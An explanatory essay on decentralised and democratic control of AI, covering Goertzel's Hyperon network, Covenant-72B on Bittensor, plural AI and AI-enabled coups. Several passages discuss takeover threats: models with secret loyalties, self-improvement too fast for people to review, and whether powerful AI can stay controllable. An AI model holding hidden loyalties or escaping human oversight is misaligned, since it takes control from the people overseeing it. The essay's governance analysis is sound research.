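# Decentralised and democratically governed AI: the safety case and the objections to its feasibility

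## What decentralised and democratic control of an AI system mean

Decentralised AI is AI that no single company, government or person controls. AI is democratically governed when the public has a real say in its rules, uses or pace of development. People who favour either usually worry that a handful of companies build the most capable systems, and that control of a system far more capable than its rivals could bring power over everyone else. Each term covers several arrangements, and a system can fit one without the other. For example, machines with dozens of different owners can work together under rules that three people are free to change, or an elected government could run a powerful AI from one building.

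### Weights and chips

Most AI systems today are neural networks, made up of layers of simple processing units that pass data from one layer to the next. Each connection between units has a strength, a number called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, explains that during training the network processes examples, and when it makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance.

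Training has two main stages. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or sound, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the model with smaller sets of examples and with rewards for good answers. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Using the finished model is a separate process, called inference, in which the model answers requests without any change to its weights.

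Once training ends, the weights are a file. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model or train it further without permission. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel notes in *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1* that the holder of the weights can therefore train away the safe behaviour the developer put in, and that whoever deploys a system decides what it is for. A company that keeps its weights closed stores the file on its own servers and lets customers send requests over the internet, so it can turn a customer away, watch for misuse or withdraw the model. A developer that publishes open weights, which anyone may download, permanently gives up most of that power because nobody can recall the copies.

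Control of an AI system also depends on who has the chips to run it. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026), a proposal for training models on consumer hardware, repeats the usual reasons why computing power helps governments control AI: it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and its supply chain is concentrated. A large data centre is hard to hide, a seller can refuse a buyer, an inspector can count the chips, and few firms can make them. Model files have none of these properties. A person who downloads a powerful model therefore gains some control over it, but serving it to millions of users, or running many copies at once, still takes hardware that most people cannot afford.

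### Blockchains, tokens and DAOs

Many projects that want strangers to build or run AI together coordinate them through a blockchain. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) likens a blockchain to a bulletin board, a public log where users can add entries but nobody can remove them. Many computers keep the log and follow a common procedure to agree on the order of its entries. Participants that check entries are called validators. In AI networks, the term also covers participants that check and score the work others submit.

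A token is a unit of value recorded in the log. The network pays validators in tokens, and many networks confiscate some of a validator's tokens for cheating. A smart contract is a program on the blockchain that carries out its own terms, for example by releasing a payment once a condition is met. A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, is a community that organises itself around smart contracts and decides by voting. Members usually have votes in proportion to the tokens they hold, so a rich member can outvote many poor ones.

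Blockchains are bad at heavy computation because every validator repeats every step. AI networks therefore train their models elsewhere and use the blockchain to register participants, record scores and pay people. This limits what a DAO can do with an AI. Members can change a smart contract directly by voting, but when they vote to change a model, somebody still has to retrain it, and the members need a way to confirm that this happened. Allen and colleagues write that governance decisions "lack teeth" until such checks mature.

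### The layers of control

Allen and colleagues informally define a system as decentralised when no one entity, or small cluster of entities, has meaningful control over it. For an AI, this raises the question of control over which part, since at least five parts can have different controllers.

| Layer | What control of it allows | Centralised form | Decentralised form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Deciding who gets to compute | One company's data centres | Machines with many owners |
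| Training | Deciding what the model learns | One organisation directs the run | Many parties contribute and none directs |
| Possession of the weights | Running, copying or altering the model | Closed weights | Open weights |
| Operation | Answering, refusing or monitoring requests | The developer's servers | A network of strangers' machines, or each user's own |
| Rule-making | Changing how the other layers work | A board or a few key holders | A vote of members or of the public |

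Open-weight models from large companies are the most familiar mixed case. Meta made all the decisions about Llama 2's development and trained it in its own data centres, but since it published the weights, nobody controls who has the model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says such models spread power and help safety research, but warns that they have greater potential for misuse. The best open-weight models are only several months behind the leading closed ones.

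The operation of an AI system can be decentralised in two ways, which differ in how they can be supervised. The first is to split a single request across machines whose owners have no reason to trust one another, as networks such as Petals do. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how to govern AI at the point of use, describes these networks, which at least have an identity that an overseer could monitor. The second is for individuals to run open weights on their home computers. This involves no network, and *Beyond Training* falls back on control of the chips for such cases.

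### Distributed and decentralised training

Policy writers often confuse two ways of spreading a training run over many places. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) proposed separate names for them in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates the run across several distant data centres. In decentralised training, a community supplies the computers and no central body coordinates the run.

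The underlying technique is largely the same. Each site trains its own copy of the model on its own share of the data, and the sites periodically exchange their changes to bring the copies back into agreement. Traditional methods needed the very fast links found inside a single data centre. Newer algorithms reduce the communication by a factor of up to 500, which may make ordinary internet connections fast enough.

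Large companies and decentralised projects spread training across sites for different reasons. Large companies do it because they need more electricity. By 2025 the biggest training runs drew well over 100 megawatts, about as much as 80,000 households use, and few single sites can supply much more. A company that trains this way keeps full control, and Kryś and colleagues expect the practice to strengthen the firms already in the lead. Decentralised projects want to pool enough computing power from volunteers and small owners to rival those firms.

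Kryś and colleagues set out the possibilities in a grid of parties and locations:

| | Computers in one place | Computers in many places |
|---|---|---|
| One party | Centralised (xAI's Grok 3) | Distributed (OpenAI's GPT-4.5) |
| Many parties | Multi-party centralised (no known example) | Decentralised (INTELLECT-1) |

The grid is useful but looser than the definitions, because it counts parties and places, whereas the definitions depend on who coordinates. INTELLECT-1, a model that the start-up Prime Intellect trained in 2024 on machines on different continents, falls in the decentralised corner, but Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Covenant-72B* that only approved participants could join. Kryś and colleagues were aware of this problem and noted that most networks keep either one server through which all copies synchronise or one organisation that assigns the work, and that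 no training protocol had yet become fully decentralised.

### Open training under three keys

Covenant-72B, a language model with 72 billion weights, went further than INTELLECT-1. Its training was permissionless, meaning that anyone who followed the protocol could take part without prior approval. Lidin and colleagues counted at least 70 participants over the run, with about 17 contributing to an average round. They published the weights under a free licence. Jack Clark, in *ImportAI 449*, judged the model respectable by the standards of 2023 or 2024.

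Examined layer by layer, the project was only partly decentralised. Outsiders could supply labour freely, but they had much less influence over what the project made. The hardware had many owners, but each had to bring at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which are data-centre equipment. A validator scored the submissions in every round and chose which would count. Participants exchanged their work through the storage service of one company, Cloudflare. Lidin and colleagues picked the training data, adjusted the training settings partway through, and did the final tuning for conversation themselves, outside the network.

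Rule-making was even more centralised. The run took place on Bittensor, a blockchain that pays participants for AI work. According to Bittensor's *Governance*, a page of the network's documentation, upgrades and other privileged changes go through three keys that belong to the Opentensor Foundation, and there is no on-chain voting. Allen and colleagues list Bittensor among the networks that use token-weighted voting, but the documentation is the better authority on this point because it records the removal of the old voting code. Bittensor's *Governance Plan* (2026) would let up to 32 large token holders and project owners review what the key holders approve, but the developers had not deployed it by mid-2026.

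The gap between open training and closed rule-making soon led to a dispute. In April 2026 Covenant AI, the company behind the model, left Bittensor, and its founder Sam Dare called the network "decentralization theatre" (The Block, *'It is decentralization theatre'*, 2026). Dare accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of cutting off token payments to Covenant AI's projects. Steeves replied that he had no power to do so and had only sold tokens, as any holder may. The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) adds that he did not answer the broader charge that he effectively controls the three keys. Bittensor's documentation confirms that the keys exist and what they can do, but it does not establish who directs the people holding them.

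In Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI project, members of the public proposed and voted on principles for a model's behaviour, and developers then trained a model on the result. The public helped set the rules, but the company kept control of everything else. Allen and colleagues report that the model showed less social bias than one trained on the standard principles, but they find that AI companies have explored such methods without meaningfully adopting them.

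### Three senses of "democratic"

Michael Dickens (2026), in *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties*, separates three things that people may mean by democratic AI. (ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability.)

- Wide access: a great many people have capable AI at their disposal.
- A democratic government in charge: there is one dominant AI, and an elected government controls it.
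- One AI that people direct by vote: there is again one dominant AI, and the public votes on what it should do.

Wide access is about who can possess and run the system, and it requires no voting. The other two senses are about how rules are made, and both are compatible with a single data centre and a single copy of the weights. *4 ways to think about democratizing AI* summarises an older scheme by Elizabeth Seger, which distinguishes between democratising AI's use, development, benefits and governance. Dickens's wide access falls under use, and the other two senses fall under governance.

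Dickens prefers wide access because a vote can become a way for the majority to control everyone's life. The argument comes from Andy Masley's *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, which gives the example of a town that is 80 per cent Catholic and 10 per cent Muslim. If the whole town votes on every building, the Muslims probably never get a mosque. Liberal democracies avoid this by putting some matters beyond the reach of a majority, and Masley fears that a vote on an AI's values would remove that protection. Masley still thinks citizens are entitled to a say over technologies that endanger them. The objection is strongest against a single AI for everyone, and weaker if different communities can govern different versions of a model.

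Dickens thinks wide access could keep power balanced only if capabilities advanced slowly enough that no new generation of AI could defeat all the older ones together. Enforcing that pace would require a binding international agreement, monitoring of chips and a means of shutting down any party that broke the rules. Decentralisation on one layer may therefore depend on strong central powers on another. Dickens would rather see countries agree to pause development altogether, and wishes the public could vote on whether companies may build superintelligence. Such a vote fits none of the three senses, since it concerns whether to build an AI and not who directs it afterwards.

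### One power at the top, or many

Two of Dickens's senses assume a singleton. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) for a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Such an agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and could effectively control the main features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a sufficiently powerful machine, or even a moral code that everyone came to follow and enforce.

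According to Bostrom, all of these can solve problems of global coordination. A singleton could end arms races, for instance. The danger is that a bad singleton would leave no other states to overtake it, intervene or take in its emigrants, as they can when one state among many goes wrong. It might also last forever if its surveillance were good enough.

Ramez Naam's *Two AI Futures to Choose From* uses "singleton" more narrowly than Bostrom does, for one immensely powerful AI whose trustworthy designers happened to get there first. Naam's singleton has a small group of makers behind it, so decentralisation looks like its opposite. Bostrom's need not be monolithic, and its inhabitants or their representatives could decide its goals. A network without an owner could therefore also be a singleton in Bostrom's sense, if it grew powerful enough. Spreading control of one system among many people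 is different from having many systems.

Four positions follow from these distinctions. Goertzel wants advanced AI to run on a shared global network of machines with no central owner or controller. Naam wants plural AI, a world in which many parties have access to many capable AIs that keep one another in check. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) argues that the public should govern AI through democratic processes, and others want the public to govern the pace of its development too. Sceptics reply that nobody could build a single AI system that is both decentralised and trustworthy, or that such a system would not stay trustworthy for long.

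## The case for one shared network that nobody owns

The case for a shared network starts with the worry that one group will capture artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn and reason across as wide a range of problems as a person can. In *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network*, Goertzel argues that if a single faction can capture AGI, one almost certainly will. His example is OpenAI, which began with vague promises of openness and, as he tells it, became a commercial company attached to a nonprofit with neither money nor power. He thinks financial pressure wears down even well-meaning founders, and says nobody should trust him with AGI either. He therefore wants to run AGI on a network that has no owner and that its participants govern together, so that there is nothing for one party to seize.

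Goertzel would settle for an AI that never does anything horrible to people, whatever its own values are, a condition he calls acatastrophe. Many safety researchers ask for more and want AI to share human values. He does not claim that decentralisation automatically makes AI safe. He considers both secretive companies and open-weight models that anyone can retrain and nobody can read dangerous. He thinks a readable network under collective government is more likely to be safe than either.

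### From Webmind to Hyperon

The idea of collective control over thinking machines is older than blockchains. In *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, an episode of Liron Shapira's interview series *Doom Debates*, Goertzel said he found it as a boy in *The Prometheus Project*, a 1968 book by the physicist Gerald Feinberg. Feinberg expected machines smarter than people within a few decades. As Goertzel remembers it, Feinberg proposed that the United Nations install computers around the world so that everyone could vote on what the new technology should be used for.

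When the web arrived, Goertzel decided that AI should be as decentralised as the internet. *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) recounts that his company Webmind tried in the late 1990s to run large numbers of pattern-recognising programs across the internet. He hoped to exceed the scale of earlier experiments and to keep early AGI away from centralised bodies with narrow goals. In 1995, when he was still too young to stand, he had announced a future run for US president as a "decentralizationist". The technology of the time was not good enough for Webmind, and his next system, the Novamente Cognition Engine, replaced the loose network of agents with a more tightly organised design.

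The open-source system OpenCog followed, and then its successor, Hyperon, which the team wrote mostly from scratch so that it could run at a larger scale. The network side comes from SingularityNET, which Goertzel founded in 2017 to provide decentralised infrastructure for AGI, and from the wider ASI Alliance, which he also heads. The alliance is building a blockchain called ASI:Chain, on which Hyperon is eventually meant to run.

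### How the system would work

Each of the leading AI products is built around one large neural network. Hyperon would instead combine several kinds of AI around a shared store of knowledge called the AtomSpace, a web of linked items that can represent facts, beliefs, goals or programs. Every part of the system can read the store and add to it.

Suppose a farmer asked the system why a crop was failing. A neural network might recognise yellow leaves in a photograph and record them in the AtomSpace. A reasoning engine called Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN) could then combine this observation with stored beliefs about soil and plant disease to reach a conclusion with a degree of confidence. Another component, MOSES, could write many small programs to predict which fields would fail next, test them, and produce variations on the best ones. A component called ECAN would allocate computing time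 among these activities.

The usual method of training neural networks, backpropagation, is hard to decentralise because it passes an error signal back through the entire network, so the chips need to exchange a lot of data quickly. Hyperon's developers favour predictive coding, in which each part of the network learns mainly from local information. Goertzel expects this to let large networks of ordinary computers, or modest groups of server farms, do the work of a giant data centre.

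ASI:Chain, a blockchain, would connect the machines. Its smart contracts use MeTTa, Hyperon's programming language, so a piece of the AI's reasoning could run as a contract with a public record. Most of the thinking would still happen off the blockchain because, as Goertzel accepts in *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 2*, running all of it on the blockchain under strong encryption would be too expensive.

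### What runs today

The ASI Alliance released an early version of Hyperon at the launch of ASI:Chain's first developer network in November 2025. Goertzel said then that the AtomSpace and MeTTa had become fast and scalable, but that the framework still needed work. The developer network was for experimenting, and *What is ASI:Chain DevNet, and why did they choose a blockDAG*, a page on the alliance's community site, lists creating accounts, transferring test assets and trying out applications among its uses.

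On 8 December 2026 SingularityNET announced a public test network for ASI:Chain and gave an initial 100 invited users access to Omega Hive, a platform where teams of Hyperon-based agents work alongside people. The parts that would make the system a collectively governed AGI are much further off. In April 2026, the roadmap in the ASI Alliance's *ASI:Chain* marked several of them as not started.

| Part of the plan | State |
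|---|---|
| AtomSpace and MeTTa | Working, in early form |
| Hyperon-based agents | In use by researchers and invited testers |
| ASI:Chain | Public test network since December 2026 |
| First section of ASI:Chain for running Hyperon | Not started in April 2026 |
| Audits by outsiders | Not started in April 2026 |
| Democratic governance | Not started in April 2026 |

The agents people can use are called OmegaClaw, or Omega for short. In *Wild Times in the AGI Lab*, Goertzel describes OmegaClaw as the first result of the Hyperon project that an average person can chat with. One agent, Max, has worked with about 60 AGI researchers since February 2026. In *Seeding RSI Toward ASI*, Goertzel says that OmegaClaw is "not yet an AGI".

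These agents also depend on large language models, which Hyperon is supposed to make unnecessary. According to *Build Agentverse agents and connect them to OmegaClaw*, a developer guide, a language model directs the agent and calls on the logic engines as needed. Users can choose a model from Anthropic, OpenAI or other providers. OmegaClaw therefore shows that symbolic memory and logic can work alongside a language model, but not that Hyperon can reach the same ability without the data centres that trained the model.

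Goertzel's near-term plan is also less unified than his frequent phrase "global brain" suggests. He wants many people to run their own groups of agents, instil their own values in them, and let the groups exchange what they learn. He expects a shared intelligence to emerge from these exchanges, with values that blend those of the owners. He says such a network could already run on SingularityNET's older platform.

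### Seven conditions for safety

Goertzel thinks that whether open or closed development is safer depends on seven conditions, which he calls hinges. He argues that Hyperon on ASI:Chain would turn each of them in humanity's favour.

| Condition | Question |
|---|---|
| Chokepoint | Does the first AGI need a giant, expensive computer that governments can find and watch? |
| Observability | Can people tell what the AI is doing, whether it has changed its own code, and whether someone has copied it? |
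| Takeoff | Does self-improvement speed up gradually or leap ahead? |
| Forkability | Can a person or group copy the AI and run it alone for their own ends? |
| Lead-scaling | Does the whole network keep pulling ahead of breakaway copies? |
| Offence–defence | Does an early advantage in AI help attackers more than defenders? |
| Stewardship | Do the people in charge want what is good for everyone, and are they competent? |

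### Could anyone keep AGI locked up?

The argument depends most on the chokepoint. If AGI needs a giant data centre, governments can find it and limit what it does, so a society can choose between tight control and open development. Goertzel thinks this choice disappears if AGI can run on scattered ordinary computers, because nobody could find all the machines and inspectors could not verify a pause of the kind Anthropic has proposed. People would then have to live with decentralised AI and could choose only which kind.

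This conclusion holds only if a small amount of ordinary hardware is enough to run AGI. A group that could run it on a few computers in a basement would be almost impossible to detect. But a network that needed a hundred thousand home computers would have to recruit their owners and keep the machines in constant contact, which would give a government something to act against. Shutting down such a network would be difficult, but not necessarily impossible. Goertzel also says that a small copy would be much weaker than the whole network. The weaker such copies are, the more a government could limit the most capable AI by disrupting the network.

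There is little evidence for the premise. Hyperon has not produced AGI on any hardware, and companies still train the leading models in giant data centres. Goertzel expects this to change because he thinks making models larger is improving them less than it used to. He says that over the last two generations of models, ten times as much training compute brought only about a twofold improvement on benchmark tasks, and that the gains were not in the kinds of generalisation AGI researchers care about. He gives no data for these figures.

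*Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), a report from the AGI Society, which Goertzel leads, makes the claim harder to accept. It covers the results of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which an AI explores unfamiliar environments and must work out the goal without instructions in words. The model scored 62.7 per cent with the standard software and 99.9 per cent with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. It is unclear from the scores how much of the ability came from extra computing power, but they are strong results on a test of generalisation, from a company that relies on large data centres.

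Goertzel also argues, independently of Hyperon, that new capabilities spread to everyone within months, whoever develops them first. Open-weight models do stay close behind the leading models, but many of them come from companies that trained them in large data centres and then chose to publish. A government that could inspect a data centre could also forbid its owner to release the weights. It would have more trouble preventing theft, or stopping rivals from training a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Goertzel thinks secrecy would give robust protection only if AGI needed facilities of a certain size and nobody ever found a way to shrink it, or if there were a worldwide surveillance regime.

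"Ever" is a stricter standard than a government needs. Suppose the first AGI requires a giant data centre, as today's leading models do, and engineers take five years to make it run on ordinary computers. Governments would then have five years to test it, prepare defences or agree on rules. Decentralisation during that time would be a choice, and its supporters would have to show it was better than the alternatives. They could still point to the danger of capture, which would be greater if only a few organisations could build AGI. But a network of home computers would not prevent capture, because the organisations with data centres would build AGI first. Any collective control would have to cover the data centres, for example through law or shared ownership.

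Goertzel's project could also help to remove the chokepoint, which he writes is gone "in the world this architecture brings about". Someone who wants AGI to remain controllable could read this as a reason not to build Hyperon. The natural reply is that another team would discover equally efficient methods anyway. That may be right, particularly since Goertzel publishes his ideas and code, but he offers little support for the prediction.

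### Reading the AI's mind

Goertzel's claim about observability has the most evidence behind it. Users of a neural network see its answers but usually have to guess at the reasons. PLN produces a chain of reasoning that a person can follow, MOSES produces ordinary programs, and inspectors can search the AtomSpace for the system's beliefs. SingularityNET says that when an Omega agent makes a mistake, users can trace it to the belief behind it, see who contributed that belief, and correct it. The software merges the correction with the earlier belief only when they are based on independent evidence, so sources that repeat one another cannot raise the agent's confidence.

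This evidence comes from the developer and concerns small teams of agents. The language model inside each agent is no easier to read than any other language model. Goertzel says his team is gradually moving control from the language model to the AtomSpace, which would help. But an AGI might hold billions of beliefs, and he describes no test of whether inspectors could find a dangerous plan among them. His idea of observability also includes being able to tell whether someone has copied the system and is running it in private, which readable reasoning would not reveal.

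Goertzel admits that nobody knows how fast AI self-improvement will go, but he argues that Hyperon would at least improve in small steps that people could understand. His team is building a procedure in which a group of agents adds one new mechanism to itself, measures the effect on a wide range of tests, and then keeps, shelves or rejects the mechanism before trying another. The procedure would leave a useful record. The team did not yet have the tests when it met in 2026 to plan the procedure, and Goertzel says it is a hypothesis that such improvements will compound.

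The plan also allows for sudden leaps. Goertzel expects that ten components might at some point "click together" and produce an improvement that no smaller set could. He told Shapira that he expects progress to accelerate once AI reaches human level, because the AI could then revise its own code and build new hardware. People would have a record of each change but might not have time to read it before the next one.

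### Copies that fall behind

Goertzel calls forkability the crux of his case. A download of open weights is a complete copy of the model, so he wants Hyperon's value to lie in the network instead, where the shared knowledge changes constantly and agents trade services and build reputations. Someone who copied the software would get none of this activity. Goertzel calls this a soft moat because it discourages people from leaving but doesn't prevent them.

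Anyone may copy Wikipedia, but few of its editors would follow, and the copy would slowly go out of date. It would still contain every article from the day it was made. A stolen copy of an AGI would likewise keep whatever it had already learned, so the soft moat offers little protection once the network has learned something dangerous.

This is why Goertzel also needs lead-scaling, the claim that the network would keep moving ahead of any copy. *Part 2* suggests one way this could happen. A logic engine faces a huge number of possible next steps, and it has to learn from experience which ones are worth taking. A network that reasons about biology, finance and many other subjects could combine these lessons into general strategies, and a copy with experience in only one subject would reason less well. Goertzel recognises that a thief might take the finished strategies, so he proposes using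 cryptography to split them among many machines.

His account of how the advantage would arise is plausible, but he doesn't measure its size. Hyperon's networks are too new to show whether a large one outperforms a small one by a growing margin. That margin may also be the wrong thing to measure, because a breakaway group might be able to do serious damage with a much weaker AI than the network's.

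For now, Goertzel encourages people to make their own versions of OmegaClaw, so that researchers can try many designs at once and borrow the best parts. But he wants copying to become hard as the AI approaches superintelligence. Somebody would have to judge when superintelligence was near, and by then many independent versions might already exist.

### Defence and stewardship

Goertzel compares the network's defences to an immune system. He argues that thousands of people could look for flaws, trace the origin of code or information, and share repairs quickly, while a closed company relies on its own testers. This is an argument by analogy, and he cites no trial in which Hyperon's participants detected or contained an attack. Openness also lets attackers study the system. Whether it helps defenders more depends on how quickly they can repair the flaws they find and whether the harm can be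 repaired at all.

Goertzel's argument about stewardship also concerns capture. He expects both companies and states to put human welfare second, because a company ultimately serves its shareholders and a state seeks its own dominance. A network's aims would blend those of its participants, which he thinks would bring them closer to the general good. He wants votes to depend partly on reputation and a constitution to limit what the majority can do. In an interview with DL Research, the developers of ASI:Chain also mentioned time locks, which delay a change so that members can object, and letting token holders delegate their voting power.

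All of this was still a plan in April 2026. A blend of participants' aims would represent humanity only if the participants were representative, and people who run AI agents and hold tokens are a small and unusual group. Goertzel also expects those who play a major role in creating the network to have a privileged position for a while. His new organisation, OpenBGI, includes a foundation that would hold "irrevocable governance" over the project's mission and its open-source code. This could protect the mission from investors, but it would give considerable influence to whoever wrote the foundation's first rules.

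Goertzel's condition requires stewards to be competent as well as benevolent. Reputation-weighted voting might give more influence to people who understand the technology. He says less about how thousands of participants would make a good decision in an emergency, whereas a company's chief executive could act within minutes.

### What Goertzel concedes, and a critic's objection

Goertzel names three weaknesses in his own case. The most serious concerns fields where attack is far easier than defence and the harm is irreversible. He imagines a group using an AI a tenth as intelligent as the global network to design a biological weapon, then hiding in a bunker while it spreads. Defenders would have to be ready in every field, because attackers would need only a brief advantage in one. Goertzel responds that a company's secrets would probably leak too, so central control offers no firm protection.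 That is a fair point against relying on secrecy, but secrecy might still delay such a group, which could give defenders time to develop vaccines or better detection.

He also accepts that a determined and wealthy adversary, such as a state, might rebuild enough of the network's advantage to compete with it. He describes governance capture as an unsolved engineering problem, in part because large token holders can dominate votes. This second concession is serious because the danger of capture is his main reason for rejecting companies and governments as owners of AGI. If a few people could take over the network's votes, it would have a form of the same problem.

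Shapira, who is much more pessimistic about AI than Goertzel, doubts that a superintelligence would treat people well. Both think a superintelligence could kill everyone, and Goertzel thinks even a weaker AI could do so if it gained control of military systems. Shapira argued that people and AIs share one world, so an AI that achieved its goals might prevent people from achieving theirs. Goertzel dismissed this as a childish way to look at the universe. But he also said he had tried, so far without success, to convince himself that a superintelligence would very probably develop compassionate values even from a bad start.

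Goertzel's design does include some protection against bad goals. He says Hyperon's goal system should preserve the AI's goals as it modifies itself, and he plans to teach the AI about human welfare through work in education and healthcare. Both are still intentions, and his team would have to test them on a much more capable system. If they failed, the lack of a central controller would make it harder for anyone to step in.

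## The case for many competing AIs

Goertzel would put advanced AI on one network that nobody owns. Naam, a computer scientist and science fiction author, prefers plural AI, with many owners whose AIs check one another. Some companies could sell access to closed models while others publish theirs.

Naam fears concentrated power more than accidents or misuse. He was born under a dictatorship in Egypt and moved to the United States at age three. In the interview *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026), he recounts how his father discovered the extent of the Egyptian government's lies only after reading uncensored books in America. Naam expects accidents and malicious uses in a world with many AIs, as with every earlier technology. But he argues that concentrated power caused some of the worst catastrophes of the past century, while the fear of runaway AI rests largely on thought experiments. He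 therefore places the burden of proof on those who want one AI under tight control.

History is good evidence about governments but weaker evidence about AI. Naam compares AI to the printing press, the internet and mobile phones. One reader replied to his essay by imagining a world with a diversity of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Which comparison fits better depends on whether wide access to AI restrains the people and machines that would do harm.

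### Earlier versions of the argument

*Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* (Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, 2017) starts from the work of the philosopher Karl Popper, arguing that political philosophy advanced once people stopped asking who should rule and asked whether there had to be a single ruler. Much AI safety research at the time looked for the right goal to give a first, dominant AI. Peterson and colleagues thought this amounted to designing a perfect dictator, and that it made human survival depend on moral questions philosophers had argued about for thousands of years.

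Peterson and colleagues proposed to build instead on civilisation, which they regard as a superintelligence that already exists. It has no single goal. People, companies and machines make requests of one another, and voluntary deals tend to leave the parties better off. New AIs could join it, each serving different people and none strong enough to dominate. They added that anyone able to give the first AGI a good goal should also be able to stop it from taking over, and could spread the technology instead. That may be true, but a team with such an AI might prefer to keep it to itself.

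Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, put more weight on defence. His *My techno-optimism* (2023) introduced d/acc, or decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration, which means speeding up technologies that protect people more than they help attackers and that do not hand more power to a central authority. In *d/acc* (2025), Buterin says he combines defence with decentralisation because free and decentralised societies do best where defence is easy. He expects easy attack to lead to a period of war, followed by rule by the strongest.

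Buterin also criticises people who want to decentralise AI without working on defence. He thinks they might prevent one group from becoming dictators but would leave everyone exposed to attack, and that sooner or later somebody would offer protection and stay in power permanently.

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, add an economic reason to spread AI. Some oil-funded governments neglect their citizens because they do not depend on taxing their work. Drago and Laine fear that AI able to replace human labour would put every government and large company in that position. They want to avert catastrophes with defensive technology, spread AI tools that make people more productive, and democratise institutions. Defence matters partly because they expect the public to respond to an engineered pandemic or an attack by a rogue AI by accepting emergency powers that governments would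 never give back.

### No one can seize power alone

A would-be dictator has traditionally needed soldiers, police and officials, any of whom may refuse an order. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, warn that AI could replace these people and so remove this check. They see particular danger in AI that obeys one leader, models with secret loyalties built in by a developer, and a small group's exclusive access to the best AI for strategy, hacking or weapons design.

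Wide access helps most against plots that rely on exclusive access to a powerful AI, because rival companies, other branches of government and other countries would have comparable systems. It helps less against secret loyalties in the AI itself. If every ministry used the same company's model and that model had a hidden loyalty, more access would only spread that loyalty. The ministries would need models from different makers and a way to inspect them. Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing advanced capabilities with several independent bodies, which is much narrower than giving them to everyone.

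Naam thinks competition can last because customers can easily switch between language models, whereas operating systems tie people to one platform. He considers several competing companies with closed models much safer than one laboratory, and thinks open weights add protection. Easy switching limits a company's power over its customers, but a company could still keep its best model for itself, and one that meant to seize power would not need customers. Dickens tries to address this by having developers release each small improvement to everyone before making the next.

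In June 2026 the US government showed how much leverage a state can have over a few developers. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and customers did not get them back until 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order that month described government access to new models as voluntary and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result was still licensing in practice.

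Competition between companies offered little protection here, because one government had power over both. Weights that people had already downloaded would have kept working. For Naam's side, this is a strong argument for open weights and for developers in more than one country. Someone who fears dangerous models will draw the opposite lesson, since the government stopped two models within a day and could not have done so if their weights had been open.

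In late July, 235 companies signed a letter organised by Microsoft in defence of open weights. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reads the letter as an attempt to prevent government limits on open-weight models, and calls the concern reasonable after what happened to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The signatories also had money at stake. Nvidia, for example, sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model.

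Buterin's fear of concentrated power extends to companies that put safety first. The blogger Scott Alexander had defended a fallback he calls Plan C, in which safety-minded companies build the largest lead they can, pause together just before AI becomes truly dangerous, and use the remaining time to make it safe. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) objects that this is functionally the same as a nationalist's plan to win the race, because each side believes it is the good one. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) summarises his argument that if several companies adopted the plan, each could come to see the others' progress as a threat.

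Alexander replied that he would much prefer a pause agreed by everyone, including governments, and after that a pause among the safest companies (quoted in Pace, 2026, *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*). Buterin's objection is a good reason to distrust Plan C, but it does not show that a world with many powerful AIs would be safer, because a race among a hundred developers could be as reckless as a race among three.

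### Defenders gain the same tools as attackers

Naam calls wide access the best way to let people secure their own websites. If only a few companies can use the best AI for finding security flaws, everyone else has to wait for their help. The software developer antirez shares Goertzel's doubt that secrecy would last, since one person with access and bad intentions could leak the weights. By contrast, companies release open models after testing them, and usually after similar models have been available to paying customers for some time.

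Publishing a model gives it to every attacker, whereas a leak might never happen. Bengio, Hadfield-Menell and their co-authors also find little research on safety tools made for open-weight models.

If attack is easier than defence, giving everyone equally capable AI does not give defenders an equal chance. The hardest case, which Goertzel concedes, is an engineered pathogen that causes irreversible harm. Access to AI would not by itself provide people with a vaccine against it.

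Buterin's answer is to make the physical world harder to attack. He imagines a pandemic in 2042 in which portable testers detect the virus in the air, filters remove much of it, and any modern medical facility can produce a vaccine from published instructions. If each infected person would normally infect three others, measures that prevent more than two-thirds of infections bring that number below one, and the outbreak shrinks. Because filtration already prevents many infections in his story, it is enough for 60 per cent of people to wear a mask when their tester beeps and stay at home when they test positive.

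*The Intelligence Curse* lists measures that could start sooner. Companies that make DNA to order could check their customers and screen orders for dangerous sequences, including ones that no known pathogen contains. Cities could monitor wastewater, and ultraviolet lamps in ventilation systems could kill germs in the air. Drago and Laine also expect the need for materials and laboratory skill to keep limiting attackers.

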